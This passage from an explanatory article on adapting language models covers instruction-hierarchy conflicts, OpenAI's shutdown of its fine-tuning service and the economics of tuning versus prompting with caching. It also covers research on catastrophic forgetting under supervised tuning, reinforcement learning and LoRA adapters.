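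Models still vary widely in how they handle conflicts between system prompts and users. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight instruction-tuned models on such conflicts over formatting, wording and style. Some tended to follow the system prompt, others tended to follow the user, and the rest favoured neither. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight. The conflicts were mild, chosen because a program can score them, and models may behave differently when safety is at stake. But *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which closed commercial models also failed to give the system prompt priority.

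The weaker models may detect a conflict between the system prompt and the user without resolving it as the developer wants. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but a linear probe like the ones used to study lost refusals could predict from its hidden states which instruction it would follow. Shifting those states in a suitable direction raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. That experiment covered one model and four conflicts, and it required access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model do not have.

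Agents need to distinguish more levels of authority than most models learn. The refund agent may receive text from the shop's owner, a branch manager, a customer, an order database and another company's agent. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), training covers fewer than five levels, and it is unclear whether models can generalize to more.

xAI later said that Grok's system prompt had told it to match the tone of users' posts. Musk's explanation on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", sounds like a failure of instruction hierarchy, but a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would still have obeyed that system prompt. Only limits trained into the weights, such as refusals, could have stopped it. Developers who build on another company's model depend on those limits and on its hierarchy training, and an update to the weights can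 change both even when the developers' own prompts stay the same.

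## The cost of repeated tuning and OpenAI's closing of its tuning service

Developers who rent a closed model can tune it only while its owner allows it. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI began closing its tuning service for customers. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is withdrawing, gives the timetable. Organisations that had never tuned a model lost access on 7 May, and those that had not used a tuned model in the past 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

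A tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires the model it was tuned from. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models. In October, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with everything tuned from them. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although on the same page it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. A customer who starts a tuning job on the last possible day will have little more than a week to use the resulting model. The two dates cover every model on OpenAI's September price list for tuning, so by mid-January the service will have no tuned models left to run, except perhaps for customers who arrange dedicated capacity.

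OpenAI told developers it was closing self-serve fine-tuning because newer models follow instructions and formats much better, "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and it was seeing fewer uses that require tuning (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). OpenAI may have contributed to that decline itself, because it offered tuning on nothing newer than GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from April 2025. A customer who wanted the abilities of GPT-5.5 could only prompt it.

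Customers complained about this narrow choice in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One asked whether the money they had spent tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) objects more generally that large AI companies increasingly train their models for their own harnesses, the software that runs an agent's loop and tools. This training makes the models harder to use in other harnesses. If a prompt can't override a behavior learned in that training, developers who have lost access to tuning have no other way to change it.

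### Why tuning has to be repeated

The refund shop would have to tune its agent again if OpenAI retired the model, the refund limit changed, or its transcripts no longer resembled what customers ask, for example because of new products or new kinds of fraud.

The training run is usually the cheapest part. If the shop trains three times on 600 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each, it uses 3.6 million tokens. At OpenAI's remaining rates, this costs 18 dollars on GPT-4.1 mini and 90 dollars on GPT-4.1. Checking the transcripts at five minutes each takes a person 50 hours. The shop must then test the new model on the new rule, its old work, and its refusals, which even harmless training data can weaken. Reinforcement learning costs more to run. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed it at 100 dollars an hour for o4-mini in September 2026, before that model's retirement.

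With an open model, a developer can sometimes avoid retraining when a new version appears. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) subtracts the old model's original weights from its tuned weights and adds the difference to the new version:

θ_new + (θ_old, tuned − θ_old)

The result often performed about as well as the new version's own tuned model. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) instead trains a small correction, such as a LoRA adapter, to rely less on the parts of the network that updates change most. This method does not carry over when the developer pretrains the new version from scratch, as Meta did for Llama 3 after Llama 2.

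Prompts also need retesting on a new model. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra, the model is more likely than its predecessors to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption. A refund agent that used to work out which coat the customer meant might now ask. OpenAI supplies text that developers can add to the prompt to counter this, and advises them to run typical requests through both models before switching. The shop needs the same test cases whether it tunes or prompts, but it can repair a failed prompt by editing a few lines. It may not need to edit the prompt at all, since the prompts GEPA evolved on a small Qwen model also worked on GPT-4.1 Mini.

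### How many calls tuning needs to pay for itself

Tuning can save money by shortening the prompt. Let C be the full cost of one round of tuning, including people's time, and R the number of rounds over the life of the system. Let p be the cost of a call with the long prompt and t the cost of a call to the tuned model. Each call to the tuned model saves p − t, so tuning breaks even after

N = R × C / (p − t)

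calls. Suppose a round costs 2,000 dollars, and tuning removes 3,000 tokens of policy and examples from a prompt that costs 1 dollar per million tokens. If nothing else differs, each call saves 0.3 cents and N is about 667,000. If the shop has to tune four times, N is about 2.7 million. At 1,000 calls a day, the shop would need almost two years to recover the cost of one round and more than seven years to recover the cost of four.

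A very large company can recover the cost quickly. In April 2024, OpenAI reported that tuning had let the job site Indeed cut the tokens in its prompt by 80%, and that Indeed had then grown from under a million messages a month to about 20 million. At that volume, Indeed makes 667,000 calls in about a day.

Falling prices raise the break-even point because tuning saves less money on each token it removes, and the shop has to decide whether to tune before it knows the next price. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Terra from 2.50 to 2 dollars per million tokens, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that the cuts came three weeks after the models' release, while OpenAI was under pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. By November, GPT-6.1 Terra cost 1 dollar per million. With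 the other assumptions unchanged, one round of tuning would have paid for itself after 267,000 calls in early July, 333,000 in August and 667,000 in November.

### Prompt caching

The discount on recently processed text, which made ACE's long playbooks cheaper to read, also reduces how much money tuning can save. As a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with exactly the same text, the provider can store the results for that text from the first request and reuse them for the second. The shop should therefore put its policy at the start of the prompt and the customer's message after it. If the prompt began with the customer's name instead, prompts for different customers would differ from the first line on, and the provider could not reuse the results for the policy.

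If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the saving from tuning falls to 0.03 cents a call, and break-even rises to about 6.7 million calls for one round and 27 million for four. OpenAI's November prices include this discount for GPT-6 Astra, at 1 dollar instead of 10. For GPT-6.1 Terra, cached input costs a twentieth, which doubles both break-even figures. Storing the text costs extra, at 1.25 times the input price for 30 minutes or 2.5 times for 12 hours, so caching saves little for a shop that gets only a few calls a day.

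The formula's example also assumes that a token costs the same on a tuned model as on an ordinary one, but OpenAI charged twice as much for tuned GPT-4.1 mini. The table shows what 1,000 calls would cost at OpenAI's published prices if each call had a 200-token answer and 500 tokens of input, plus a 3,000-token policy that only the ordinary model needs.

| Model and method | Cost of 1,000 calls |
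|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, policy in the prompt | $1.72 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, policy in the prompt and cached | $0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, tuned | $1.04 |
| GPT-6 Luna, policy in the prompt and cached | $0.18 |

Without caching, a 2,000-dollar round of tuning would take about 2.9 million calls to recover its cost. With caching, p − t is negative, so tuning loses money on every call. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers who are losing GPT-4.1 mini. The cost given for Luna excludes policy storage and any reasoning tokens, but even at several times that cost, it would be cheaper than the tuned model.

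OpenAI's claim that prompting is cheaper is therefore correct at OpenAI's own prices. The calculation assumes that both methods work equally well. Tuning could be worth far more than the tokens it saves if the tuned model makes fewer wrong refunds, or if a small tuned model replaces a large prompted one.

### What successive rounds erase

Each round of tuning can also damage what the model learned in earlier rounds. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting. InstructGPT's lower benchmark scores were an early example.

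Laskar, Fu and TN of Dialpad, which sells customer-support software, measured it on work much like the shop's in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026). They trained more than 200 versions of 13 open models. In one test, they tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B on four tasks, one after another. The table's rows follow the order of training. Intent classification (identifying what a customer wants) is scored by the percentage of exact matches, and the other tasks by how much the model's words overlap with a reference answer.

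| Task | Untuned | Tuned on this task only | Tuned on all four together | Tuned on each in turn | Each in turn, with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classification | 89.7 | 99.5 | 97.7 | 25.9 | 78.6 |
| Question answering | 49.0 | 39.6 | 39.8 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 38.2 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| Chatbot replies | 29.4 | 42.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 39.6 |

After the fourth round, the model was far worse at intent classification than before any tuning. LoRA prevented much of the loss, but the model tuned with it still ended up below the untuned one. When the researchers reversed the order of the tasks, the model scored 98.9 on intent classification, which now came last, and its score on chatbot replies, which now came first, fell to 27.4. Question answering got worse even when it was the only task, perhaps because there were only 200 training examples and they came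 from a simulation, while experts wrote the test questions.

Training on all four tasks together avoided most of the forgetting. To do the same, the shop would keep every old transcript, correct those that a new rule has made wrong, and train on the whole collection in each round. The cost C in the break-even formula then grows with the collection.

Ordinary tests can miss this kind of damage. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tuned seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and compared them with the originals on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, one Qwen model with 80 billion parameters improved by 0.4% on a standard knowledge test but lost 16.4% on tests in other languages. A shop that checked only its English transcripts would miss that loss. In a controlled comparison, supervised instruction tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7%,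 while direct preference optimization lowered them by under 3%. Larger models did not consistently lose less. These losses came from a single round of further training, so they do not show how damage builds up over several rounds.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, compared supervised tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images, on seven sets of questions in turn. With supervised tuning, the model's accuracy on the first set fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end, and its accuracy on MMMU, a general test not used in the training, fell from 52.1% to 40.1%. With reinforcement learning, its MMMU score rose to 54.2%, and its accuracy on the seven sets was close to that of a model trained on all of them at once.

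Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied why reinforcement learning erodes a model's earlier abilities less than supervised tuning does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning used GRPO, with a reward for right answers and no penalty for drifting from the original model. It left scores on older benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lowered the older scores much more, especially after training on mathematics.

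Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct answers, and the two methods choose among them differently. Suppose the refund agent has to explain that a manager must approve a payment. The original model, π₀, writes correct reply A half the time, correct reply B a tenth of the time, and something wrong otherwise. Reinforcement learning rewards whichever correct replies the model produces. It can remove the wrong ones and keep A and B in their original proportions, at 83% and 17%. In supervised training, the transcripts might happen to contain only B, and the model has to move almost all its probability there. The distance from the old behaviour to the new behaviour π is

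D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

This is about 0.51 for the first result and 2.30 for the second, although both models are always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct behaviour closest to the model's original behaviour. The title refers to Occam's razor, but favours the nearest solution instead of the simplest.

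They also found that this distance, measured only on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets on other tasks. In a small network that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even, the distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting when they measured it from the old model to the new one, and 93% in the opposite direction, which their proof uses. In the language models, it explained 71%. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less accurately.

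In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, they trained a language model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and it forgot roughly as little as it did with GRPO. The source of the answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. The shop could have its own model write the transcripts, keep the correct ones for training, and repeat the process as the model changes. AgentTuning instead trained Llama 2 on trajectories from GPT-4.

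Later papers mostly agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised tuning, but they disagree on why. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skill even though it had moved further from the original by the same kind of measure. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure and found two models that had drifted almost equally, though one kept 95% of its earlier performance and the other 83%. Supervised tuning doesn't always do worse. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model and Google's Gemma on answers from a large Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model forgot far less than Gemma, probably because answers from a closely related model require less change. On one difficult science test, it also beat the models trained by reinforcement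 learning.

Some researchers have tried to change supervised tuning itself so that the model forgets less. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes most of the forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts one continuation and the training text has another. Leaving those tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks. The shop could not leave out all such tokens, because some are needed to correct a model that confidently predicts the wrong refund limit. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) keeps all the tokens but adjusts the size of each training step to the current loss. It reports 93% less forgetting on average, with accuracy on the new task close to that of normal tuning.

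Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. As the model improves, the problems that still teach it something change, and it can lose answers that it found earlier in the same run. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by collecting the successful attempts from such runs and using them for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learning to program, accuracy on each problem ended an average of 12.4 points below its best level with the original order, and 4.3 points below with the shuffled order. Developers can't shuffle attempts that the model hasn't made yet, but mixing earlier successes into later training also reduced forgetting.

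### Separate adapters for separate tasks

A developer can avoid overwriting one task with another by giving each its own LoRA correction, also called an adapter. A server keeps one copy of the original weights in memory and adds the right adapter for each request. Adapters are so small that dozens fit alongside one model. The shop could retrain its refund adapter after a rule change without changing the one for deliveries, and could switch back to the old version.

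This protection depends on starting each adapter from the original model. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) tuned a model that handles both text and images. Training a fresh adapter to generate images barely changed the model's text predictions, but when the image training continued from an adapter that had already learned a text task, the model could write only blank space. LoRA may forget less partly because it learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small Google model from 2018, on a series of tasks. Forgetting was 19.9% with full tuning and 0.6% with LoRA, but LoRA's average accuracy at the end was also lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%.

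A system with separate adapters also needs a way to choose which one handles each message, and a wrong choice can lead to much worse answers. In Laskar and colleagues' tests, a Qwen3-8B model tuned for chatbot replies scored 18.1 on question answering, compared with 49.0 for the untuned model. A customer who asks about a refund and a late delivery in the same message may need two adapters at once.

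Averaging a specialist's weights with the original model's made such mistakes less harmful. For Qwen3.5-9B, averaging raised scores on other tasks by 13 to 16 points and slightly improved the specialist's own task. But the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost almost 10 points on its own task in one set of tests. Thede and colleagues also found a trade-off on legal data, where averaging and LoRA both reduced forgetting only by reducing what the model learned.

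### Tuning services that remain

Other companies still offer tuning. According to Sawers, Google offers it for Gemini through Vertex AI, and Amazon offers it for Claude through Bedrock. Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, lets developers write their own training procedure for open-weight models while the company runs the hardware. Tinker trains LoRA adapters, which lets many customers share the same machines, and customers can download the adapters they train.

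Sharing matters because a private copy of a model costs money even when nobody is using it. If a rented GPU costs 2 dollars an hour, a month costs 1,440 dollars. In the example above, the same money would pay for 8 million calls to GPT-6 Luna. A small company that wants a tuned open model therefore needs either a service that charges by the token or enough customers to keep a GPU busy.

Companies with that many customers have good reason to tune open models. Laskar and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four kinds of customer-support work at once, and it scored higher than the closed commercial models they compared it with on both their public and internal tests. The closed models were given instructions but no worked examples, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. The main measure also rewards answers that use the same words as the reference, which tuning teaches directly. Even so,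 Dialpad could tune the open model on its own call transcripts and keep the weights for as long as it liked.

Sawers also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, who argues that developers have split into two groups. A few companies, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train more than ever and run reinforcement learning continuously on their own products. Most others now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a fixed model. Arize and Tessl, which published Sawers' article, both sell software for the second approach, so they benefit if developers accept Voss's argument. But the arithmetic for a shop with 1,000 calls a day also favors keeping the model fixed.

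Open weights also remove the risk of a deadline like OpenAI's. Customers with tuned GPT-4.1 models can take their training transcripts elsewhere, but not the weights. OpenAI also scheduled its prompt storage service to close on 30 November 2026, and told customers to move their prompts into their own code.
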